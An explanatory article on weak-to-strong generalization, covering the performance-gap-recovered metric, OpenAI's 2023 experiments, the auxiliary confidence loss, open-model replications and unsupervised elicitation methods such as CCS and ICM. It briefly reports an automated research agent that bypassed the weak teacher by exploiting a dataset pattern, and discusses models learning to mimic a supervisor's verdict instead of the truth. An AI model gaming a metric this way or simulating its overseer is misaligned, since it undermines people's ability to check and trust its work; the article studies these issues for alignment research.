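# Weak-to-Strong Generalization as Elicitation of Latent Capability

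## The experiment and the two ways to read it

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model, trained on the answers of a less capable one, becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI named the effect and devised the standard experiment for it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They offered the experiment as a small-scale stand-in for a problem they expected, in which people have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Researchers still disagree about what the effect shows. It may mean that a model can learn to follow a supervisor's aims even where the supervisor's own judgement fails. Or it may mean that a capable model needs only a little training to use abilities it already has, which would help anyone who wants a more capable model, for safety or otherwise.

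### Labels, and what happens when nobody can check them

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing, and picks up facts, languages and a good deal of programming. The resulting base model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra gave the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It had learned enough about illness that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but when asked a health question, it tended to continue the text as a random internet user might.

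In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of examples, each paired with a label, which is the answer the model should give. The label may be yes or no for a sorting task. For a chatbot, it is often a person's judgment of which of two replies is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such judgments to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

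The method works when the people judging the outputs can tell good from bad. They can usually do this for a short summary, but given a million lines of intricate code, the example Burns and colleagues use, they may be unable to tell whether it does what the user wanted or is safe to run. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the same worry about code that people cannot parse. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that models had not reached that point when it was written, and that reviewers could still follow what a model did by reading it and wanted help mainly because there was so much to read.

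Researchers cannot study the full problem directly, because they would need a model more capable than people and an answer key that people could not write. Burns and colleagues instead used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a larger model in place of the superhuman system.

### Three models and one ratio

The experiment has three steps, and it works for any task with known answers.

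1. Researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. They then run it on fresh examples and keep its predictions, some of them wrong, as weak labels.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels. The student never trains on the correct ones.
3. They fine-tune a second copy of the large model on correct labels. Its performance is the strong ceiling, meant to capture everything the large model can do on the task.

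The researchers then give all three models the same test. Step three requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the real problem, but the researchers use them here to measure performance.

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, and the student recovers 15 of them, so the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, one that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0. The ratio needs some care when the gap is small. If the supervisor gets 78% and the ceiling 80%, a student that gets 79% has a PGR of 0.5, though it beats its supervisor by only one point. The ratio can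 also be computed from measures other than accuracy. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, computes it from ROC AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

On a test of 1,000 questions, the 60% supervisor gets 600 right and the 75% student gets 750. So the student correctly contradicts its supervisor on at least 150 questions, even though training rewarded it for agreeing with the supervisor, mistakes included. Burns and colleagues point out that, with unlimited data, simple training on weak labels should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. A positive PGR therefore means that the student has failed to copy its supervisor exactly, and that it is more accurate as a result.

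### Eliciting and teaching

Burns and colleagues expected this because, they argued, a strong pretrained model should already represent the things a supervisor cares about. If it can write complicated code, it should also have some grasp of whether that code follows the user's instructions. The supervisor's labels then only have to "elicit what the strong model already knows", rather than teach it something new. The paper's subtitle, *Eliciting Strong Capabilities with Weak Supervision*, mentions capabilities but not safety or intent.

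Eliciting an ability means getting a model to use something it can already do, while teaching adds an ability it lacked. A latent capability is one that a model acquired in training but does not show by default. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced the code-writing model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can get it to perform the task by drawing on abilities it already has. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) notes that people have elicited previously unseen abilities from models long after release.

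*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions a language model may have, can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. It is hard to see how so small a change could hold a new skill, but it could plausibly bring out one the model already had.

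Behaviour before training does not settle which of the two is going on, because a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same wrong answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that looks at the course of training instead. For each training example, record how badly the model predicts the label just before it trains on that example. Add these losses up, then subtract what the finished model would lose on the same number of new examples:

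EDL = (sum of losses on the n training labels, each taken before the model trains on it) − n × (average test loss of the finished model)

The result, excess description length (EDL), estimates in bits how much usable information the model took from the data. Suppose two models start out guessing on yes-or-no questions, so that each label takes one bit to encode, and both end up answering perfectly. If one needs 3 examples to get there and the other needs 80, their EDLs are about 3 bits and 80 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the first looks like a model that already had the ability and only had to identify the task.

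Donoway and colleagues illustrate that kind of uncertainty with the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both fair replies. One example shows which reply the task calls for, without teaching any arithmetic. On real models, *Bits That Count* finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits from one example. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand moved a later task from the teaching pattern to the eliciting one and lowered the information threshold by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. So the distinction is measurable, though a model can fall anywhere between the extremes. The measure does not transfer directly to weak-to-strong experiments, because it assumes that training and test labels come from the same source.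 In these experiments, only the training labels contain a weak model's errors.

### Two readings of the same gain

On the elicitation reading, the strong model gained the ability to do the task in pretraining. The weak labels indicate which of its many abilities the task calls for, much as a prompt would, and fine-tuning makes that ability the default. Errors in the labels do limited harm as long as the labels still indicate the right task. This reading implies nothing about whose purposes the ability serves.

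The safety reading is a claim about intent. A supervisor wants something, such as true answers or code without hidden flaws, but can recognise it only in easier cases. The student trains on the supervisor's judgements and then delivers what the supervisor wanted in the hard cases too, including those the supervisor labelled wrongly or could not judge. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the company's own summary of the work, asks whether the strong model will follow the supervisor's "underlying intent". The sentence before describes the task as eliciting latent knowledge, so both readings were present from the start. *Scalable oversight and weak to strong generalization* discusses the safety version alongside scalable oversight, which tries to make the overseer stronger, whereas weak-to-strong work tries to get the right behaviour from a weak overseer's flawed signal.

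"Intent" is a loose word for what the experiment measures, because the supervisor, a small model fine-tuned on correct labels, has no wishes of its own. The correct answers stand in for what the supervisor meant, and a high PGR shows that the student matches them. Few people would object to this substitution for a task like telling a positive film review from a negative one. It matters more when the question is whether a model's report about its own work is honest, because the supervisor's judgement can then differ from the truth in ways that favour the model.

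The two readings are compatible because the elicitation reading concerns where the student's competence comes from, while the safety reading concerns which competence the training selects and how far that selection holds. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) combine them in *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization*, where they prove that weak human feedback can align a superhuman model without degrading its capabilities, by eliciting latent knowledge. The Codex paper builds elicitation into its definition of misalignment. Under that definition, a model is "intent misaligned" if it gives one output when the user would prefer another, even though it can give the preferred output and can tell which one the user wants. Codex wrote buggier code when its prompt contained subtle bugs than when the prompt was clean. Getting it to write the better code therefore counts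 as an alignment fix, and it also improves the product for paying customers.

Still, elicitation alone is not enough to support the safety reading. A strong model might be able to work out whether a medical claim is true and also predict whether a hurried doctor would call it true. If hurried doctors supply the labels and the two answers agree on most claims, fine-tuning could bring out either ability. Both would count as elicitation, since the model already had both abilities, but only the first would give the doctors what they wanted. In the second case, the model learns to output what a person would say instead of its own best prediction. Burns and colleagues call this a "human simulator", a term they take from earlier theoretical work.

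### Four tests

PGR cannot separate the two readings because it measures only the size of a student's gain, not its source. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. They scored every method by PGR and stated that they considered methods "with or without leveraging generalization". One agent, working on mathematics problems, found that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and it skipped the weak teacher. This method exploited a pattern in the dataset, so it supports neither reading, and Anthropic disqualified it. Four other questions are more useful for telling the readings apart.

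One way to test the two readings is to remove the weak labels and see whether the gain remains. If a strong model does equally well with a plain prompt, or after training only on the consistency of its own answers, then it did not need the supervisor's labels. That would favour the elicitation reading and leave the safety reading with little to explain on that task. There would still be some human input, since somebody chose the task and worded the prompt.

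If the gain also appears where the strong model has no latent knowledge to draw on, elicitation cannot fully explain it. Either weak labels can teach, or the student is merely averaging out random errors in them. Early evidence suggests that the gain does depend on prior knowledge. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of pretraining checkpoints and found that the effect emerges only as pretraining advances. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) qualifies this slightly, because the student in its mathematical model draws on pretrained knowledge but still has to acquire the feature that the task depends on during weak-to-strong training. The safety reading usually presupposes prior knowledge, so a finding that the gain needs it would not count against that reading.

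The medical example suggests also testing whether the effect holds when the intended answer differs from the one that is easiest for the model to give. On most benchmark tasks, the correct answer is also the natural one for a pretrained model, and a smaller model's mistakes are surprisingly hard for it to copy. Burns and colleagues built a crude case where copying was easy by including the weak supervisor's answer in every prompt, and the gain almost disappeared. They expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human supervisors easy to copy too. This test matters most for the safety reading, because a supervisor who cannot check the work also cannot tell whether the model gave the intended answer or the easy one.

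A final question is whether the method works equally well for ordinary capabilities. The 2023 experiments included chess puzzles alongside a reward-modelling task. If a technique improves chess and honesty by the same amount, it is a general training technique and a dual-use result, useful both for safety and for improving AI systems more broadly. The safety reading could still be true, but the case for treating the work as safety research in particular would be weaker, because every developer would have a commercial reason to do it anyway. Burns and colleagues regarded some overlap as a healthy sign. They wrote that if their findings never proved useful with existing models, that would be evidence they were on the wrong track, and they proposed a near-term milestone of getting GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision no better than GPT-3 could provide.

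## What OpenAI's 2023 experiments found

Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task, supervisor and student they tried, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the task. With plain fine-tuning, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap on language questions. Students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap when predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. RLHF relies on these predictions, and the low figure was one reason the team concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

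### Models and tasks

All the models were base models from the GPT-4 family, with the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from this family that performs roughly as well as GPT-2. The experiments did not use the released models GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

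Most of the experiments used 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and the sentiment of tweets. The team turned each one into a set of yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice science question became several items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer to be judged correct or incorrect. Yes and no were about equally common, so guessing would score about 50%. The supervisor trained on half of the data and labelled the other half. These weak labels were probabilities, such as 0.8 for a likely yes, so the student also received the supervisor's level of confidence.

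In the chess task, the model was given the moves of a game so far and had to produce the best next move. The puzzles came from Lichess, with 50,000 for the supervisor, another 50,000 for the student and 5,000 for the test. The pretraining data already included chess games, but only games between fairly strong players, whose moves were not always the best.

For reward modelling, the team used OpenAI's own human comparisons of ChatGPT replies. It did not then train a chatbot to score highly on the resulting reward model, so the accuracy figures do not show whether a weakly supervised reward model would remain reliable under that kind of training.

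During development, the team checked its methods against the correct answers many times, which could have led it to pick methods that happened to suit those tests. As a safeguard, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

### What plain fine-tuning recovered

On the language tasks, PGR stayed above 20% even when the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute than its supervisor. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. The increase with student size is the more hopeful trend for safety, because the gap between people and the AI systems they supervise may keep growing.

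In chess, by contrast, PGR fell as the student grew for any given supervisor. It could exceed 40% when the student was only somewhat larger than the supervisor, but it was close to zero with the smallest supervisors. Some large students with very weak supervisors even played worse than the same model did before any fine-tuning, so training on weak labels drew out less chess ability than a plain prompt would have. PGR does not measure this harm, because it compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling, not with its own performance before fine-tuning.

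Reward modelling gave the weakest results, with a PGR that was usually around 10% and almost never passed 20%, even when supervisor and student were close in size. Human researchers have made slow progress since then. When Wen and colleagues tuned several earlier methods for their 2026 experiments, most still reached a PGR of only about 20% on test sets that included chat preferences.

Burns and colleagues listed as an open question why results differed between language tasks and reward modelling. On the elicitation reading, one possible answer is that pretraining may leave a model better able to judge whether a science answer is correct than to predict what ChatGPT's labellers tend to like.

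### Training the student partly on its own guesses

The most successful of the team's improvements changes what the student trains towards. The auxiliary confidence loss keeps the usual penalty for departing from the weak label and adds a second term, which rewards the student for being confident in its own current answer:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

Here f(x) is the probability the student gives to "yes" on question x, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's probability. The third quantity, f̂_t(x), is the student's own answer rounded off: 1 if f(x) is above a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predicting something other than the target, and α sets how much the second term counts. The two penalties are equivalent to a single one with a blended target:

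target = (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x)

Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 0.2 chance of being correct, the student gives it 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. Plain fine-tuning would pull the student down from 0.7 towards 0.2. With α at 0.75, the student's 0.7 rounds up to 1 because it is above the threshold, and the target becomes 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8. Training now pushes the student up towards 0.8, further from its supervisor.

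The team raised α gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learned the task almost entirely from the supervisor's labels at first, and its own guesses counted for more once it had some idea of the task. The team also reset the threshold for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes". This added a small piece of correct information, since the researchers knew that they had balanced the datasets. Resetting the threshold made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few settings.

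With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The method was slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it helped little or did harm when supervisor and student were close in size. Burns and colleagues acknowledged in the same announcement that the method "still doesn't work on ChatGPT preference data".

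The stated aim was for the student to learn the supervisor's intent without imitating its mistakes, but nothing in the formula represents intent. At full strength, three quarters of the target comes from the student's own answer, so the method should help where the student's early guesses are better than the labels and entrench its errors where those guesses are worse. This dependence on the student's own guesses favours the elicitation reading. The method also resembles self-training and entropy minimisation, older techniques that researchers developed to improve accuracy using unlabelled data, without any particular concern for safety.

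The confidence loss reduced copying as intended, lowering the student's agreement with the supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a handful of settings, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the supervisor's labels, even though it had trained only on those labels.

### Smaller steps and extra reading

In chess, small gaps between supervisor and student gave good results and large gaps gave poor ones, so the team tried replacing one large step with several small ones. In this procedure, called bootstrapping, the smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels fresh puzzles for a larger one still. The team used two intermediate sizes before the final student. Accuracy then kept rising with student size instead of levelling off as before, and PGR improved most for the largest students. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping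 helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling, where large gaps had not been the main problem.

For reward modelling, the team tried to make the task more familiar to the student before training it on labels. It took the conversations and replies from the ChatGPT comparison data, removed the human preferences, and trained the model to predict the text of all the replies, good and bad. This generative fine-tuning raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the team gave the ceiling model the same extra training. When the team also stopped training at the best possible point, PGR reached about 30 to 40%. Finding that point requires the correct labels, which would not be available in practice.

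The extra training text contained no preference labels, so the student must have learned more from the same weak labels because it had become more familiar with the subject. That is easier to explain as elicitation than as the supervisor passing on its aims. Burns and colleagues caution that people or stronger models had written some of the replies, so the text may have shown the student good answers of a kind that would be missing from a truly superhuman model's training data.

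Many other methods failed. Training only on the labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were correct, but stopped helping at around 70 to 80%. Results did not improve with stronger limits on how far the student's parameters could move, averaging the parameters over training, or requiring the same answer to a rephrased question. The team did not tune each method carefully, so these failures are weak evidence against any one of them.

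### Signs that the ability was already there

If weak labels mostly show a model which task to do, a short prompt should often work nearly as well. The team tested this on seven language tasks by putting five labelled examples in the prompt, without any training. Most of the models did poorly, but when the five labels were correct, the largest were competitive with fully fine-tuned versions of themselves on many tasks. Five examples can hardly teach a model commonsense or ethics, so these models must already have had most of what they needed.

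Prompts with weak labels did worse than prompts with correct ones. But for the largest students, a prompt with five weakly labelled examples did about as well as, or better than, plain fine-tuning on all the weak labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both of these methods.

The team also studied what it called salience, meaning how easily a concept can be extracted from a model's internal representations. To do this, it trained a linear probe, which is a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations while leaving the model itself unchanged. If a probe can tell right answers from wrong ones, the model already represents the difference in a fairly accessible form.

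A probe trained on correct labels reached 72% accuracy on average when applied to the unmodified base model, while fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels reached 82%. The team then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a probe on the result with correct labels. This probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap between the first two results, and was noticeably more accurate than a weakly trained student's own answers. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, but some of that improvement did not show up in its answers.

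This result supports the elicitation view, with two qualifications. The final probe needed correct labels, which a real supervisor would lack. Training on weak labels also changed the model's representations, so the ability was not already present in its final form. However, the team probed only the last layer, and the same information may have been available in earlier layers.

Yao and colleagues found that the gain emerges only as pretraining advances, and salience seems to develop along with it. They took checkpoints (copies saved at successive points in pretraining) from two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, and trained each one on weak labels for helpfulness and harmlessness preferences. Students trained from roughly the first 15 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints essentially failed to beat their supervisor. Students from later checkpoints did better, until the improvement levelled off.

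Linear probe performance on a checkpoint predicted the student's eventual success better than the usual measure of pretraining progress did, and in one setting it accounted for about 90% of the variation. Some of that correlation comes from the design, because Yao and colleagues froze the model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student was itself a kind of probe. The elicitation reading would predict the failure of the early checkpoints, which does not depend on this correlation.

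The language models in the 2023 experiments had probably read many examples of the tasks they later performed. To see whether the effect depends on this, Burns and colleagues turned to images. Their supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labeled photographs. The students were two models pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The team trained linear probes on the students' representations using AlexNet's labels. The smaller student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%. The larger reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%.

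Neither student had trained on a classification task, so the result shows that weak labels can draw out knowledge a model learned only indirectly. But the larger student finished more than ten points below its ceiling, so the weak labels failed to draw out a good deal of what its representations could support.

Elicitation may not explain the whole gain. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested 12 pairs of open models on 15 of the language tasks. They compared each student with a ceiling model, which is the same strong model trained on correct labels. The student correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, which they attribute to elicitation. It also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong. They attribute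 this to knowledge learned from the supervisor, since the ceiling model failed these questions despite its correct training labels.

The second figure is harder to interpret than the first. These are yes-or-no questions, and two training runs of the same model will disagree on borderline cases, so a student could get some right by luck without learning anything from its supervisor. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more on tasks where their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's, which makes some real transfer more plausible. The pattern held, though much more weakly, after they controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

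### When the student copies its supervisor

The 2023 students picked up some of their supervisors' errors. After plain fine-tuning, a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the two share some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy commonly rose and then fell, well before the student had finished one pass through the training data. The student was gradually learning patterns in the supervisor's labels, both correct and mistaken, whereas ordinary overfitting comes from memorising particular examples, usually over repeated passes through the data.

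Stopping training at the best point would have raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, compared with training to the end. Finding that point requires correct labels. The confidence loss considerably reduced overfitting to the weak labels on the language tasks.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found the same kind of overfitting in mathematics. They also found that filtering out wrong labels, the obvious remedy, can lower the quality of the remaining questions, and the student then generalises poorly to hard ones. Their two-stage method improves both the labels and the questions, and with some models it recovered the whole gap.

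In the 2023 experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. This was reassuring, and also surprising, because the larger students had more capacity to copy the errors and received the same training. A small model's mistakes are apparently hard for a large pretrained model to learn, at least from limited data.

If so, the gain should depend on what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. To test this, the team built supervisors that used only some of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce their judgements exactly. Students trained by these supervisors barely improved on them. The team then made labels that were just as accurate overall but wrong at random, and students trained on these did much better than the labels. Random errors largely cancel out over many examples, so a student can outdo its labels for a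 purely statistical reason.

A second experiment compared six sets of labels with the same error rate but different patterns of error. In one set, the errors fell on the longest questions, and in another, on the questions that the strong ceiling model had answered correctly with the most confidence. PGR varied greatly across the sets. When the errors followed an easy rule, such as question length, the student learned them much faster.

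The most extreme test put the supervisor's answer in every prompt, in a sentence such as "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, though the confidence-loss results varied widely between tasks.

The strong student had the same pretrained knowledge in both versions of this experiment, and the labels were equally accurate. The only difference was that the student could now match the labels by copying the supervisor's verdict from the prompt instead of answering the question, and it did. Elicitation therefore requires both that the model has the intended ability and that training finds it more easily than any other way of matching the labels. For the safety reading, this is the most worrying result in the paper, because the student stopped doing the intended task as soon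 as copying became easy. The case is extreme, since a real supervisor would not write the verdict into the question, but a model that could predict the verdict almost perfectly would be in much the same position.

Human supervisors would presumably make most of their mistakes on hard questions, so the team also studied easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model trains on correct labels for easy cases and is then tested on hard ones. In chess, training on easy puzzles improved models' performance on average, and often on puzzles well above the training difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the trained models did no better than the untrained model, or slightly worse. The language results were more encouraging, as large models often did well after training only on easy questions, though adding harder ones generally helped. For the language questions, the team had to estimate difficulty from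 which models could answer a question, or by asking GPT-4 which of two questions was easier, and neither method is a reliable guide to what people find hard.

### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. The first, which they call pretraining leakage, is that the pretraining data consists largely of text by people, who can already do most of the tasks in the experiments. Simple science questions like those in the SciQ dataset, for instance, almost certainly appear in that data in some form. A superhuman model may have abilities that no person has demonstrated, perhaps learned by trial and error in reinforcement learning, and these may be harder to bring out. The team suspects that leakage inflates the results of prompting even more than those of fine-tuning, because a prompt works best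 when the model has seen similar text.

Leakage is compatible with the elicitation reading of the 2023 results and, if anything, explains where the students' abilities came from. But it makes the results harder to extend to abilities beyond the human level. The DINO experiment gives only limited reassurance about this, because it shows that a model need not have seen the task itself, but the task was sorting photographs, which people do well.

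The second difference is how easy the supervisor is to imitate. Nothing in particular about GPT-4's training required it to predict a much smaller model's errors, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting human errors. The trend for larger students to copy fewer errors could therefore reverse when the supervisor is a person. To test this, Burns and colleagues suggested having third-graders supervise the strongest models, because their labels would contain human errors and adults could still supply the right answers.

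### Repeating the experiment with open models

Outsiders did not have access to OpenAI's largest models or its ChatGPT data, but the basic effect is easy to reproduce. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The tests covered 25 datasets, made up of the 22 language datasets and a few additions. Every model was almost perfect on four of them, which left no gap to recover. Llama 3 outperformed its supervisor on all of the other 21.

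EleutherAI then tried a range of modifications, mostly without success. In one, the trained student relabelled its training data, and a fresh copy of the model then trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. Training only on the examples that the student was unsure about did not convincingly help either. The researchers also used the weak labels to train probes on the strong model's activations. They tried using these probes as the final classifier, to filter out suspicious labels, and to produce new labels. All three did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training, though they beat it on some datasets.

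The confidence loss did somewhat better than plain fine-tuning on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. EleutherAI points out that this is roughly what the 2023 results would predict for models of this size, since the large improvements in those experiments came with much bigger students.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the same loss with a 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B, on three of the datasets and got mixed results. Their supervisors were the original GPT-2 and the more capable Qwen-1.8B.

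| Supervisor | Dataset | PGR, plain fine-tuning | PGR, confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ (science questions) | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 4% | −11% |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 21% | 27% |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 45% | 59% |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 18% | 33% |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21% | 21% |

On BoolQ, the effect of the confidence loss depended on the supervisor. With GPT-2, which answered only 65% of the questions correctly, the loss left the student worse than GPT-2 itself. With the better supervisor, which answered 79% correctly, it nearly doubled PGR. The loss amplifies the student's early guesses, so this is what one would expect if poor labels make those guesses worse. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports a slight improvement from the loss, with its weight α set low, at 0.2.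 No gain in these open-model tests came close to the jump from 25% to 80%, but none of the tests used a student as large as GPT-4.

EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly all of the strong model's latent knowledge about these tasks, which would explain why EleutherAI's modifications added so little. Another explanation is that the modifications were not good enough. On many datasets the student still fell short of the strong ceiling. If EleutherAI is right, the strong model must have learned the difference from the correct labels, and the ceiling would overstate how much there was to elicit.

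## Experiments that remove or replace the weak labels

If a strong model does as well without the weak labels as with them, the labels contributed little on that task, no matter how high the PGR is.

PGR can overstate how much the weak labels contributed, because it leaves out the strong model's accuracy before training. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling 80%, so PGR is 0.75. If the strong model already scored 72% with a plain prompt, the labels added only 3 of the 8 points between the prompted model and the ceiling, or about 0.38 of that gap. If it scored 76%, training on the labels lowered its accuracy, but PGR would still be 0.75.

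Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, built this comparison into their measure. They trained models on easy questions with correct labels, tested them on hard ones, and calculated the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

All three terms are the same strong model's scores on hard questions. The formula also works for weak labels if the student's score and the strong ceiling replace the two trained scores. Hase and colleagues argue that the untrained baseline matters when an untrained strong model greatly outperforms a trained weak one, as it did in their experiments.

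Measuring from the strong model's starting accuracy instead of the weak supervisor's can also make the weak labels look more effective. Averaged over the runs of Goel and colleagues, the strong models started at 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below their supervisors. Training on weak labels raised their accuracy by 7.4 points, and training on correct labels raised it by 11.2. These averages give a PGR of about 0.46 when measured from the supervisors' accuracy, but the weak labels produced about 66% of the gain that correct labels did.

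Both calculations depend on how well the untrained model is prompted. A base model that can do the task may still score near chance if the prompt leaves the task unclear. Researchers have therefore looked for better ways to get answers out of a model without labels, an approach known as unsupervised elicitation.

### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a year before the weak-to-strong experiments. CCS uses the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear yes-or-no question.

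For a question such as "Are cats mammals?", the researchers write one text that answers yes and another that answers no. They run the model on both and record its internal activations. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which makes the activations differ for a reason unrelated to truth. To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. They then train a linear probe to turn each set of activations into a probability that the text is true. For each question, the probe's loss is:

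loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻ is the probability that the "No" text is true. The first term enforces consistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01.

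Across five models and ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for prompting and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. It closed about a quarter of the gap between the two. When the prompt began with a series of wrong answers, UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy on that model stayed above 80%, so the correct answers were still present in the activations. The wrong answers did not mislead most of the other models.

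The loss does not specify which of the probe's two groups is "true". The researchers scored both possibilities and kept the better one, which introduces a very small amount of supervision. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) also points out that CCS assumes the desired knowledge is the most salient difference left after the yes/no difference is removed.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

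Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got results much closer to those of training on correct labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a base model label a whole dataset and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. They describe unsupervised elicitation as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization that ignores the weak supervision.

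ICM looks for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictory pairs)

The first part measures mutual predictability. To calculate it, the researchers put the other labelled examples in the prompt and measure the probability the model assigns to the remaining label. The result is high when all the labels follow a single concept that the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. It is also high if every label is "true", so the second part subtracts points for contradictions. Labels contradict each other if, for example, they mark two different answers to the same maths problem as true, or both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". The weight α sets the balance between the two parts.

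There are far too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, or return to an earlier one, and give it the label the model finds most likely given the rest.
3. Repair any contradictions this creates, which may mean changing earlier labels.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the drop and as the search goes on.

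Occasionally accepting a lower score helps the search escape early mistakes. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one dataset fell only moderately.

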